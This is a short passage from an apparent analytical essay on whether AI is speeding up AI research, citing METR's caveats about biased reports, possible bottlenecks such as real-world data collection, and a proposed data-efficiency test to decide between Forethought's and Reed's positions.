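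In another note, METR (2026) explains that such figures are hard to interpret because reports of AI contributions to research favour successes, and because faster progress in capabilities doesn't by itself show how much of it AI caused. People also may not notice a bottleneck until progress reaches it. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* observes that few people saw the importance of good training environments before they proved useful, and lists real-world data collection among the possible next bottlenecks.

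A more direct test would measure how much data successive training methods need to reach a fixed level of skill. Forethought's position would be much stronger if that amount fell steeply both for programming and for jobs that depend on observing people or physical systems. If it fell only for tasks whose answers a program can check, Reed's position would be much stronger.
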